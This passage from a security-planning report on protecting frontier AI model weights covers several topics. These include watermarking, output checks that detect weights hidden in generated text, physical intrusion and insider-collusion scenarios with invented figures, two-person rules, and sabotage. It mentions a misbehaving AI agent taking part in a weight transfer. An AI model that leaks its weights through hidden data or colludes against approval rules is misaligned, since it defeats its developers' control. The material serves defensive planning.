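Brown and colleagues tested three changes to the weights themselves. One was to train a model to be harder to compress, but this made a compressed copy only 3 to 10 per cent larger. Another was to have the server regularly rearrange the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. An attacker can largely undo this by converting each piece to a standard form, so the scheme is not enough alone.

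The paper favors a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. The watermark does not prevent theft, but it could let the owner identify which server a stolen copy came from. It takes a tenth of a second to compute and was still readable after further training. However, that training was only about a thousandth of the amount used to restore a compressed model, and the experiments did not include deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, so it may not survive the attack that the paper itself describes.

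Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a model's output for stolen weights hidden in the text. A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If a separate trusted server repeats the calculation with the same seed, it should choose almost the same text, and unexpected choices may be carrying hidden data. Because small differences between machines can also change the choices, an attacker can still hide some data. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic usable for hidden data. For a 1-terabyte model on a busy service, they estimate that the check would extend a theft from about one day to more than 200.

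An attacker who compressed the file by a factor of 14 would bring those 200 days back to about two weeks on the same service. The example laboratory sends much less data, so it would gain more from the check. If fake accounts receive a tenth of its answers, or 6 gigabytes a day, and the attacker can use a tenth of that, the 72-gigabyte copy takes 120 days without the check and more than six years with it. The check doesn't help if the model itself writes the hidden data as part of its normal output, because the trusted server would then produce the same text.

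### Two lists of threats to AI data centres

The NIST draft and the IAPS report both describe threats to AI data centres, but their lists have little in common.

| | Guo and Tomlinson | IAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The computing environment | Decisions made in planning, building and running a data centre |
| Threats listed | Fourteen headings, from firmware and prompt attacks to hardware faults and legal compliance | Three neglected techniques: side channels, hardware supply-chain attacks and weight exfiltration |
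| Ranked first | No overall ranking; firmware threats are "among the most significant" | All three, with no order among them |
| Theft of weights | A few sentences under data security and insiders | One of the three priorities |
| Supply chain | Formally out of scope, but discussed for hardware, software, data and models | Hardware |
| Left out | Site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling, personnel | Wider cybersecurity, including how developers build and deploy models |

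A side-channel attack infers secrets such as encryption keys from a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Guo and Tomlinson mention side channels only in passing, under other headings. Their only point about outgoing data is that some high-security sites can limit how fast it leaves through their gateways.

The lists differ mainly because they serve different purposes. Guo and Tomlinson survey what could go wrong, including faulty chips that silently produce wrong results. IAPS looks for the areas where defenses most urgently need improvement, and selects problems that are specific to AI hardware, require a state's abilities and are not clearly any one vendor's responsibility. Stolen passwords meet none of these conditions, yet they may well be a more common way to break in. A developer that read the IAPS list as a ranking of likelihood would spend too much on shielding and too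 little on sign-in security.

Neither list includes estimates of how likely an attack is or examples of how several weaknesses combine into a theft, so a planner still has to write the scenarios. Lava Labs published a third list, reported by SecurityWeek, that also ranks firmware and hardware compromise first, partly because unrelated customers now share machines designed for trusted operators. This reason applies strongly to a rented data centre, but much less to a laboratory that runs only its own work on its own isolated servers.

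IAPS also recommended that NIST develop a security standard for AI data centres in phases, starting with current best practice and rising to protection against attacks by states. The NIST draft, open for comment until 25 September 2026, is groundwork for future guidelines and does not yet contain requirements that a site could pass or fail.

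## Physical attack and close access from outside

An outside physical attacker has no authorised access to the site and tries to obtain a copy of the weights by getting close to the equipment, or to a device that gives access to it. A cap on outgoing data does not stop such an attacker from carrying a drive out of the building.

### Four kinds of close access

In a covert entry, the attackers get in without anyone recognising them as intruders. RAND cites thieves who posed as overnight janitors at a London bank and fitted its computers with devices that record typing. A real cleaner who did this would count as an insider. A capable attacker can also anonymously hire local criminals to get in, so a foreign agency doesn't have to risk its own people.

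A device planted in or near equipment keeps working after the person who planted it leaves. RAND lists a USB cable with a hidden remote-control chip at $180. A device with its own radio also bypasses the example laboratory's cap. If such a device reaches the unencrypted weights and sends out 10 Mbit/s, the full terabyte takes about nine days and the 72-gigabyte compressed copy takes 16 hours. In its SL3 list, RAND suggests sweeping the premises for unauthorised devices every month or so. If the attacker plants the device at a random point in a 30-day cycle, and the sweep always finds it, the full copy gets out about 69 per cent of the time. Daily sweeps would prevent that but would not reliably stop the compressed copy, so the laboratory would do better to block radio signals from leaving the room.

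A nearby attacker can also mount a side-channel attack by reading signals that hardware leaks. According to RAND, many experts think these signals carry too little data for anyone to steal a full set of weights. An encryption key is a much easier target because it is so small. At one bit per second, stealing a 256-bit key takes just over four minutes, while a terabyte takes about 250,000 years. In one experiment that RAND cites, researchers used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room.

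In an open seizure, the attackers use or threaten force. They expect the defenders to notice, and they rely on finishing before anyone can stop them.

The table gives invented entries for the example laboratory.

| | Covert entry | Placed device | Leaked signals | Open seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Three | One visitor | Two specialists | Twelve, armed |
| Equipment | False identification, tools | A small device with a radio | Antennas and recorders | Weapons, cutting tools, vehicles |
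| Site knowledge | Floor plan and guard routine | Which machines can reach the weights | Which machine handles the key, and when | Floor plan, guard numbers, location of weights and keys |
| Time on site | 15 minutes | Two minutes, but the device stays for weeks | None, but weeks in the next building | 20 minutes |

A scenario has to state how long the attackers' equipment can keep collecting, as well as how long the attackers are on site. In the two middle columns, the visitor leaves within minutes and the signal specialists never enter, so time on site alone would hide the main danger.

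A scenario may also take place in an employee's home or hotel room. If the laboratory keeps weights only on its servers, as RAND recommends from SL2 upwards, someone who steals a laptop gets at most a way to log in.

### Armed break-ins and military takeover

The table gives RAND's estimated chances of success for five kinds of close access.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
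| Direct access to sensitive machines | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Leaving a portable device | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Reading leaked signals | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

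The OC3 figure for armed break-ins looks low, since that grade includes well-resourced terrorist groups. RAND's example is a data facility in Chicago where robbers incapacitated the guard and took server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. But the robbers took hardware worth thousands of dollars, and thieves who wanted weights would also have to find the right machines and defeat the encryption. The scores for physical attacks and leaked signals are also among the ones the experts disagreed on most.

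RAND includes military takeover as the extreme case. It thinks an army could capture a data centre without much difficulty, because armies train for much harder targets. But RAND expects a takeover to be enormously costly and to provoke serious retaliation, so the low score probably reflects states' reluctance to attack more than the data centre's physical security.

RAND's 20 per cent rule places protection against a takeover in SL5. But the physical measures in its overview of SL5, such as heavier guarding, supervised access and device inspections, would not stop troops. SL5 is meant to stop most, but not all, top-priority operations, so a takeover can be an exception. A planner who excludes takeovers should say so and still decide what happens to the weights if soldiers arrive.

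According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), no US federal agency is responsible for leading a national response when someone targets data centres, because the industry lacks formal status as critical infrastructure. A laboratory can arrange for its own guards and the local police to respond to burglars, but it should not assume that a larger force is ready to help.

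### Delay and response

Physical protection works if, after an alarm sounds, the attackers need more time to finish than the guards need to arrive. A strong door is therefore most useful behind a sensor, because any time the attackers spend opening it before they are detected gives the guards no extra time to respond.

Suppose three burglars want to steal the drives that hold one of the example laboratory's stored copies of the weights, and the laboratory has failed to encrypt the drives. The figures below are invented.

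| Step | Minutes needed | Chance of an alarm at the start | Minutes left at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the fence | 1 | 50% | 14 |
| Get through the outer door | 2 | 50% | 13 |
| Get through the data-hall door | 4 | 80% | 11 |
| Open the rack and remove the drives | 3 | 50% | 7 |
| Leave the site | 4 | None | 4 |

Guards who arrive eight minutes after an alarm are in time if it came from the fence or either door, but a minute late if it came from the rack. The burglars succeed only if all three earlier sensors miss them. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5 per cent, so the guards arrive in time in 95 per cent of attempts. If the guards take 12 minutes, an alarm at the data-hall door is also too late, and their success rate falls to 75 per cent.

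This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently and that guards who arrive in time win. Three guards could arrive early and still lose to the twelve armed attackers in the open seizure scenario.

### When the target is a file

Guards who stop the burglars at the gate recover the drives, as they would stolen nuclear material, but they cannot recover a copy of the weights that the burglars have already sent out by radio or telephone.

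If the burglars already have an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a drive the laboratory threw away without wiping, they need only the key from the rack. The key is small enough to send out as soon as they have it, so the four minutes they take to leave the building no longer count as delay. An alarm at the data-hall door now gives the guards seven minutes instead of 11, but they need eight. The chance of stopping the theft falls from 95 to 75 per cent, even with the same building and guards.

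The laboratory can make the key or the weights unavailable faster than its guards can respond. If an alarm erases the key within ten seconds, even an alarm triggered at the rack is early enough. The burglars then succeed only if all four sensors fail to detect them, so the laboratory stops 97.5 per cent of attempts. It could protect weights on a running server similarly, by wiping the memory and cutting the power.

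This works only if the alarm sounds before the attackers have copied what they need, and if they cannot disable the mechanism before it acts. It does not protect against a planted device or a receiver next door that nobody has noticed.

Every other copy on the site has to be encrypted, and no spare key can be within the attackers' reach. RAND's SL5 list includes a policy of having no alternative way to retrieve a key. If attackers hold staff at gunpoint, nobody in the building should be able to restore access. The laboratory also needs a copy of the weights at a different site, under a different key, so that it still has the model after making the weights at this site unrecoverable.

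Batteries and generators keep a data centre running, so cutting the mains supply is not enough to shut it down. Even a complete shutdown may leave data in memory. RAND cites attacks that recover encryption keys from memory chips after a computer loses power, so the system should overwrite keys and weights before it shuts down.

False alarms are the main drawback. If a false alarm shuts down the servers once a month and each restart takes 12 hours, the laboratory loses six days of computing a year. The laboratory could require two sensors to detect an intruder before anything shuts down, but if each detects 80 per cent of intruders independently, both will detect only 64 per cent. An attacker who wants to disrupt the laboratory could also set off the alarm.

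### Gaps in existing standards

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation compared common security standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. The standards included four NIST documents (the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and the AI Risk Management Framework), the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit scheme and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. The foundation concluded that these standards work well for the environments they were written for, but were not designed for AI training.

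One of its six main gaps concerns physical security and leaked signals. Outside classified environments, data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against such leaks. Another gap concerns checkpoints, the snapshots of a model that developers save during training so they can restart after a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, so a physical scenario that covers only the finished weights may omit the least guarded copy. The other four gaps concern traffic inside the computing cluster, the management network, the hardware and firmware supply chain, and detection and response.

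The gap in detection and response also affects automatic shutdowns. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. A manager who has to approve a shutdown during a long training run may hesitate long enough for the burglars to take the weights. The laboratory should decide in advance which alarms trigger an automatic shutdown.

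The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to an established standard such as SP 800-53 until a dedicated AI standard exists. The draft SL5 standard does this for most of its controls. A separate NIST effort will cover the perimeters and buildings that Guo and Tomlinson left out.

### Rooms built for classified intelligence

Thiergart and colleagues take the construction rules in the draft SL5 standard from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, because SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent. They adopt only part of ICD 705, and which part depends on whether the developer is planning only against theft.

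Every machine with a network path to the protected models must be in a "Red Zone". The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound, and it has no windows unless safety codes require them. Openings for power, cooling and fire suppression must not weaken the barrier. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so nobody can follow an authorised person in.

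The draft requires shielding around the zone, filtered power and only wired equipment to protect against leaked signals. The racks that process the most sensitive models get their own shielding, and cables that carry their data out of the zone run through hardened conduits with alarms. The radio shielding would also block signals from the planted transmitter that monthly sweeps often missed, unless the attacker could connect it to a cable leading out.

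The draft also sets alarm response times: five minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, and 15 if it is locked in approved containers while the room is empty. A running server is closer to the first case, because it holds usable weights even when nobody is there. At the example site with unencrypted drives, guards who arrived within five minutes would be in time whichever of the four sensors raised the alarm, but a 15-minute response would be too late because the whole theft takes 14 minutes. A response time is therefore useful only if the planner also knows how long the barriers would delay an intruder.

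These rules are a strong starting point against covert entry and leaked signals, but Thiergart and colleagues suggest that SL5 may require an updated ICD 705 and additions for AI data centres. They also let the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the facility. Because that person works for the company that pays for the building, an outside inspection would give other people more reason to trust the result. The drawbacks of strict access are another reason why RAND's highly secure data centre design would not suit most users.

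### Sites shared with other tenants

The Foundation for American Innovation examined only data centres with one owner and one tenant. In a shared building, other customers can have a legitimate reason to be in the same data hall, so an attacker who rents a rack there starts past the fence and both doors. In the example with unencrypted drives, the attacker needs only seven more minutes to open the laboratory's rack and leave, so guards who take eight minutes arrive too late. A locked cage that takes four minutes to open and has an 80 per cent chance of triggering an alarm would give the guards enough time to stop 80 per cent of attempts.

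When a laboratory rents space in a data center, the landlord usually controls the guards and the power supply, and will not shut down the whole building to protect one tenant. The laboratory therefore needs a way to shut down its own racks, and a contract that specifies how fast the guards must respond.

Some customers share machines as well as buildings. Guo and Tomlinson warn that one customer's program might escape its assigned part of a machine and reach the host computer or adjacent memory. In January 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a graphics chip's memory. RAND notes that this data might include model weights. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends keeping weights on machines that no other organisation uses. That prevents this kind of leak, but it does not stop other customers in the building from entering the hall where the machines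 are kept.

### Sites abroad

The delay and response rule depends on the responders being on the owner's side. When a facility is in another country, the police and army answer to the host government, which may itself want the weights. RAND's low scores for military takeover are less reassuring there, since a government that seizes a building on its own territory may face less retaliation than an invader would. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, the country's army sent soldiers into data centres nationwide.

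A host government may be able to gain access without force. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that local law may let officials compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, and that even close allies' interests can differ from those of the United States. A court order would not trigger an alarm, and erasing keys during an official search might be a crime. A scenario for a foreign site therefore needs to specify what the host government can lawfully demand.

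Brookings also warns of covert access and of dependence on the host country. Data centres are expensive to move, so the host could use them as leverage in a dispute, and a developer might find it hard to leave even after discovering a spying device. The issue is pressing because President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026, though such strikes don't give anyone a copy of the weights.

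The Brookings paper begins a nine-month project funded by Google.org and does not yet estimate how likely or severe each risk is. It argues that the useful question is which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. The example laboratory could train its most valuable model at home and send abroad only models whose theft it could tolerate. It could also keep the keys at home and require foreign servers to request one whenever they restart. If the servers were seized, the laboratory could refuse the next request, but weights already in memory would stay exposed until the memory was wiped.

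## Joint and separate scenarios

The example laboratory now has scenarios for a criminal group on its network, an employee who can read the weights, and burglars at the data-hall door. Each is a separate scenario, in which one type of attacker acts alone. In a joint scenario, different attackers or methods work together in one operation, as when an employee turns off an alarm for the burglars. A laboratory that can stop each attacker acting alone may still lose its weights to two of them working together. The list of possible combinations is open-ended, so the planner has to decide which ones to write down.

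### Four meanings of "combined"

Planners can mean four different things when they call threats combined.

| What the planner combines | Example at the laboratory | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| An insider and an outsider | A criminal group bribes a storage administrator to add an account to the list of readers | The group starts with access it would otherwise have to win |
| Several insiders | A reader requests a large transfer and an infrastructure manager approves it | Two people pool permissions that the laboratory meant to keep apart |
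| Cyber and physical methods | An intruder on the network turns off the door sensors before burglars arrive | One method removes a barrier to the other |
| Unrelated threats | The planner adds up the yearly chances of hacking, insider theft and burglary | Only the risk total; no attack gets easier |

A risk total that adds up separate threats leaves out joint attacks, though a planner may assume it includes them.

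The IAEA uses "collusion" to mean cooperation with an illegal or malicious purpose, either between insiders or between an insider and an outsider. This excludes employees whom the attacker has deceived. But an outsider gains an administrator's permissions whether the administrator sells their access or loses it to a phishing email, so a planner should count deceived helpers as well as willing ones.

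### Adding up unrelated threats

Suppose the laboratory estimates that, in a given year, it has a 4 per cent chance of losing the weights to outside hackers, a 3 per cent chance of losing them to an employee acting alone, and a 1 per cent chance of losing them to burglars. The chance of at least one theft is

P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3) = 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.99

or about 7.8 per cent. The formula assumes that the threats are independent, meaning that news of one theft would not change the estimates for the others. That may be false, since a badly kept list of staff accounts would help hackers and employees alike.

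The assumption matters little for a total like this one, because however the threats are related, the total must lie between 4 per cent, the largest single figure, and 8 per cent, the sum of all three. The more serious problem is that each figure describes an attacker acting alone, so none includes an employee who helps hackers. If the laboratory thinks such a theft has a 2 per cent chance, it has to add a fourth term, which raises the total to 9.7 per cent. It has to estimate that 2 per cent by working out how the joint attack would go, because the formula can't provide it.

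### Three barriers and one recruited insider

Independence matters much more when an attacker has to get past several barriers. Suppose the laboratory has three: the sign-in to its storage systems, a second person's approval for large transfers, and monitoring that should stop a theft in progress. Each fails against one attacker in ten. If the failures are independent, an outsider's chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. If the barriers always failed together, the chance would be 0.1, a hundred times higher.

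Now suppose that 5 per cent of attackers recruit an insider who removes two of the barriers. The overall chance of success is

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00595

or about 0.006, six times higher than without insiders. The few attackers with inside help account for 84 per cent of the successful thefts.

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends on several premises.

| Premise | How it could be wrong |
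|---|---|
| The attacker has to get past all three barriers | A forgotten copy elsewhere might have none of them |
| Each barrier fails with a chance of 0.1 | A skilled group will do better than a careless one |
| The barriers fail independently against an outsider | One flaw in shared software could open two of them |
| 5 per cent of attackers recruit an insider | The laboratory has no good way to measure this |
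| The insider always removes two barriers | They might lose their nerve or report the approach |
| The third barrier works as well as before | The insider might explain how to avoid it |
| Attackers with and without inside help are equally skilled | Those who can recruit someone probably have more skill and money |
| Each attacker tries once | A patient group can try many times |

The laboratory has the most control over how many barriers one insider can remove. The next table changes only that premise.

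| Barriers the insider removes | Overall chance of success | Compared with no insiders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | The same |
| One | 0.00145 | 1.5 times |
| Two | 0.00595 | 6 times |
| Three | 0.05095 | 51 times |

With these figures, dividing up duties lowers the risk more than strengthening each barrier. If the laboratory halved the failure rate of all three barriers but one insider could still remove two, the overall chance would be about 0.0026. If it left the barriers as they were but made sure no insider could remove more than one, the chance would be 0.00145.

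A fourth barrier of the same quality would help little if the same insider could remove it too. An outsider acting alone would be a tenth as likely to succeed, but the overall chance of success would fall by only 14 per cent. A planner who looked only at the separate scenario would report a tenfold improvement.

The 5 per cent figure is the hardest premise to defend, but the conclusion holds with a lower one. Even if only 1 per cent of attackers recruited an insider who could remove two barriers, those attackers would account for half of the successful thefts.

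### The case for separate scenarios

Separate scenarios keep the number of cases manageable. The laboratory has 85 people who could take the weights or help release them, and they form 3,570 possible pairs and 98,770 groups of three. The IAEA acknowledges that it is difficult to write enough scenarios for collusion between insiders, because each insider has different access, authority and knowledge.

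Grouping people by role solves much of this problem. The 85 people fall into five roles (readers, storage administrators, infrastructure managers, contractors and cloud technicians), which give 15 pairs, including pairs within a role. The planner can dismiss some of these quickly. Two readers, for instance, gain no new permissions by working together, although they can copy the file twice as fast as one without triggering the alarm on either account.

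Responsibility is also clearer for separate scenarios, because the network team deals with intrusions and the guards deal with break-ins. In a joint attack, each team can miss what the other would notice. The network team might record a dead door sensor as a technical fault and never tell the guards, who would have recognised the danger. But attackers can exploit this gap whether or not anyone has written it down, which is a reason to make the teams work together. The IAEA wants physical and computer security staff to coordinate their response when an insider makes unauthorised changes to access controls. It also advises operators to examine minor warning signs together, because signs that seem insignificant separately may point to an attack.

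Controls are easier to test against one attacker at a time. If a staged attack with a hacker, a bribed employee and burglars succeeds, the laboratory may not know which weakness to fix first. To avoid this, it can test each barrier alone, then repeat the test assuming one of the other barriers has already failed.

The most serious objection to joint scenarios is that a planner can keep adding accomplices, such as a bribed guard and then a corrupt supplier, and end up with the kind of composite attacker the IAEA warns against. A fixed limit on the number of accomplices prevents this, though the limit is a matter of judgement and a real attacker may exceed it.

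### The case for joint scenarios

Capable attackers combine methods. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, exploited at least four previously unknown software flaws, according to RAND. A mechanic also allegedly plugged a USB device into the control systems or an engineer's computer. A planner who considered only network attacks could have concluded that a site with no internet connection was safe.

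Stuxnet was a rare state operation aimed at sabotage, so a developer that plans only for criminals can reasonably leave out anything so elaborate. But simpler combinations are well within criminals' reach, since RAND's experts gave leading criminal groups a good chance of succeeding with bribery.

Joint scenarios are also needed because one person can sometimes defeat several barriers at once. Experts told RAND that a few people, for example in technical operations or the legal department, may have "break glass" access for emergencies or legal requests. This access can include every relevant encryption key and bypasses many of the usual protections. The IAEA warns that an insider with privileged computer access might compromise several systems remotely and at the same time, even if they are physically separate.

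A laboratory should remove any access that would let an employee help a criminal group steal model weights, and doing so would take less work than writing more scenarios. But it first has to find out who has that access. Separate scenarios don't reveal this, because the one for a criminal group assumes that every barrier is working and the one for an employee covers only what that employee could do alone. The laboratory can find the dangerous permissions quickly by asking which person could help the criminals most.

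Cyber and physical methods can interact in the same way. In the burglary example, guards who arrive eight minutes after an alarm stop 95 per cent of attempts. If an intruder on the network first turns off the sensors on both doors, only the fence sensor can raise the alarm early enough. It misses half of all burglars, so the guards stop only 50 per cent of attempts. Neither separate scenario shows this weakness, because the sensors work in the burglary scenario and the intruder in the network scenario never reaches the weights.

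In a partial precedent, activist hackers broke into the systems of Verkada, a security camera company, and gained access to its customers' live video. RAND notes that they did not use this access for a burglary, but that someone could use it to find blind spots or turn cameras off during a break-in.

### A few bounding cases

A sensible compromise is to write a separate scenario for each type of attacker and add a few bounding combinations. A bounding combination is at least as hard to stop as the similar combinations it represents, so a defense that stops it should stop the others too. The example laboratory might choose these.

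| Combination | Why the planner chose it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal group and a bribed storage administrator | The administrator can both grant access and delete the access logs | A second approval for every new reader, and logs that administrators cannot change |
| A reader and an infrastructure manager | One can open the file and the other can approve its transfer | A third person's approval, from outside both teams |
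| Burglars and a network intruder | The intruder can turn off the sensors | Sensors on their own network, and an alarm when one stops responding |

Two attackers should have a joint scenario if one removes or greatly weakens a barrier that the other would face. If hackers and burglars both want the weights but never help each other, two separate scenarios are enough.

The planner should check how much each case represents. Defenses against the bribed administrator would probably also stop a criminal group that had bribed a reader, but not one that had bribed a cloud technician to remove a drive. The technician faces different barriers, so the laboratory needs either a fourth combination or a good reason to leave it out, such as strong encryption of the stored copies.

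### How many insiders to plan for

The planner also has to state how many insiders might collude. To withstand k colluding insiders, the laboratory must require at least k + 1 people, counting the person who makes the request, to take part in any action that could release the weights. A two-person rule is therefore enough for one malicious insider but not for two. To stop the reader and the manager in the table, the laboratory needs a third person.

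The IAEA advises operators to divide areas, duties, working hours and information so that one insider is unlikely to have enough access, authority or knowledge to complete a malicious act. Operators who follow this advice are planning for at least one insider. The IAEA discusses collusion in its guide but does not specify how many colluding insiders an operator should plan for.

A rough calculation shows why planners might plan for only one insider. Suppose that each of the 85 people has a 0.1 per cent chance of being willing to steal the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is willing is then 8.2 per cent, and the chance that at least two are is 0.34 per cent. To work together, two willing people would also need complementary roles and a way to find each other.

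But insiders are not independent if somebody recruits them. An intelligence agency that has recruited a reader has good reason to look for a manager as well, and an employee can recruit a friend. A laboratory can reasonably assume one insider if it plans only for lone employees, but should assume at least two if it plans for a state attacker.

The laboratory can also reduce the risk of collusion by giving fewer people access. Cutting the number from 85 to 30 would lower the chance of having two willing insiders from 0.34 to 0.04 per cent under the same assumptions. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer sharply reduced the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

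Each additional approval also makes delay more likely. Suppose the laboratory has four managers who can approve a transfer, and each is available 80 per cent of the time. A request that needs one manager can go ahead immediately 99.8 per cent of the time. This falls to 97 per cent if it needs two managers and 82 per cent if it needs three. The laboratory can guard against two colluding insiders with little delay, but guarding against three would hold up almost one request in five.

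### Two-person rules and their limits

A two-person rule can mean that two people must be present or that two people must approve an action. The IAEA treats it as a form of surveillance, in which two authorised people watch each other and the nuclear material. In computing, it usually means that the system won't carry out an action until a second person agrees. The draft SL5 standard requires two people to be present in its most protected rooms and two people to approve critical operations on the models.

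Neither version works if the second person doesn't understand what they are seeing. The IAEA wants both people to have a clear view, enough training to recognise an unauthorised act, and a way to report it in time to prevent a theft. For a transfer of weights, a clear view would mean the approver can see which file is leaving, where it is going and why. A manager who sees only "copy to new server" can't tell a routine request from a theft.

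The IAEA warns that the two-person rule also fails when the two people become complacent, for example through long friendship, and advises managers to change the pairs whenever possible. Rotation also makes collusion harder. If the laboratory picks the approver at random from nine colleagues and one of them is an accomplice, a thief has a one in nine chance of getting that person on each request. The laboratory would have to watch for employees who repeatedly withdraw and resubmit a request, because a thief could do this until the accomplice is picked.

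The approver should also be free to refuse. An insider who manages other staff could pressure a subordinate to approve a request, so the requester and the approver should report to different managers.

An outside attacker can satisfy a two-person approval rule alone by taking over two employees' accounts. At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and warns that the rule is worthless if an employee can bypass it, for example by forcing a change through. At SL4, it adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who controlled several employees' devices could propose and approve a change overnight, before other staff had a chance to notice and block it.

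RAND's SL4 measures for physical access guard against two colluding insiders in the building, whereas two-person approval of code guards against only one. Even two people together should not be able to reach the machines that hold the weights without further approval or validation. This extra check may come from a digital system instead of a third person, in which case the laboratory must make sure that neither of the two can control that system.

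A two-person rule is most likely to lapse during an emergency. An insider could report a false emergency to distract everyone else, or use a real one as cover. The IAEA advises operators to write response procedures that assume someone involved in the response could be an adversary. If a laboratory lets one engineer act alone during an outage, an engineer who wants to get around the two-person rule has a reason to cause one.

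### How published frameworks treat combinations

The IAEA's insider guide calls for joint scenarios most directly, suggesting that operators consider insiders colluding with each other or with outsiders, and combinations of physical and cyber attacks at the site, during transport and in the supply chain. For collusion between insiders, it suggests evaluating the measures that make collusion difficult, such as dividing up access and watching sensitive work, instead of writing out every combination. The agency's guide to design basis threats demands scenarios that cover all credible combinations, which is less practical. The American nuclear rule is narrower, since its public text mentions coordination with an armed assault only for vehicle bombs.

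RAND acknowledges that its scores for single attack vectors leave out an attacker's ability to combine them, although the experts' advice on the security levels took this into account indirectly. It also warns that vectors of different kinds can be independent paths to the weights, so extra protection against malicious code doesn't make up for a weak door. This warning applies to attackers who choose the easiest of several routes, but doesn't cover what happens when they use two together.

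RAND deals with joint scenarios mainly by requiring independent layers of protection: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND calls a layer independent if the security team believes it would hold even after every other layer had failed completely. This definition is stricter than statistical independence, and it doesn't require a list of joint scenarios. If the team is right, a system with eight layers can lose any seven and still be protected.

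RAND requires these layers mainly because attackers may use new methods or software flaws that defenders don't know about. An attacker with 50 such flaws could break through several layers of software, and is a very different problem from an attacker with two. The layers work against insiders only if nobody can turn off more than one. If one administrator manages both of an SL3 laboratory's layers, they count as a single layer against that administrator. A planner should therefore write down who controls each layer.

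Thiergart and colleagues also rely on controls that should hold when others fail. For example, their physical limit on outgoing data should work against an outsider with or without inside help. Their draft uses the term "correlated attacks" for attacks on both software and training data, not for an insider helping an outsider.

In their proposal for reports on internal AI use, Delaney and colleagues include outside attackers only when those attackers collude with insiders. They reason that a model used only inside a company is probably no easier to steal than one the company offers to the public, and may be harder. That scope is reasonable for a report on the added risks of internal use, but they also expect internal models to become more attractive targets as the gap between internal and public models grows. Outsiders would then try to steal them more often, even if each attempt was no easier,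 so a developer still needs a separate scenario for outsiders in its general security plan.

Delaney and colleagues also recognise that a misbehaving AI model and a malicious employee could contribute to the same harm. If a two-person rule lets an AI agent request a transfer and an employee approve it, an employee who controls the agent can do both. The laboratory should therefore not count an AI agent as one of the people the rule requires.

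## Theft and sabotage as different objectives

The example laboratory's planner answered yes to theft and no to sabotage on the IAEA's form for the criminal group. A group that wants to destroy or corrupt the model needs its own scenario, because it can succeed without getting anything out of the building. American nuclear rules also define separate threats for theft and sabotage.

Planners need to divide sabotage further, into physical damage and tampering with the model. Physical damage to power, cooling, buildings or chips leaves the laboratory unable to run its model. Tampering with the training data, the training process or the weights leaves everything running, but the model no longer does what its owner intended.

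| | Theft | Physical sabotage | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property attacked | Confidentiality | Availability | Integrity |
| Must anything get out? | Yes, a usable copy | No | No |
| Secrecy needed | Until the copy is out | Little, and none after the attack | Until the altered model is in use, and often long after |
| Time needed | Minutes to months, depending on the limit on outgoing data | Minutes | Little to make the change, but months until the model is trained and released |
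| How the owner notices | Perhaps never, since the original stays in place | Immediately | Tests reveal a weaker model, but may miss a hidden behaviour |
| Can the owner repair it? | No, because nobody can recall a copy | Yes, with spare weights and new equipment | Yes, if a clean earlier version exists and the owner can identify it |
| Likely motive | To use or sell the model | To delay, punish or coerce the owner | To weaken the model or make it serve the attacker |

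Monitoring, one of the laboratory's main defenses, is less effective against sabotage than against theft. It relies on staff having weeks to notice a slow transfer, and they do not have that time when an attacker wrecks the cooling plant in ten minutes.

The list of assets also depends on the objective. A thief can take any copy of the weights, while a physical saboteur can stop a laboratory from running its model without touching the weights, by wrecking its only data centre. Spare copies of the weights would not help until the hardware was replaced. A sabotage scenario should therefore list transformers, chillers and chips among the assets, and state how long they would take to replace.

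### The 2026 strikes on data centres

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment, and water from fire suppression caused further damage. The sites' guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to keep intruders out and offer no protection against drones.

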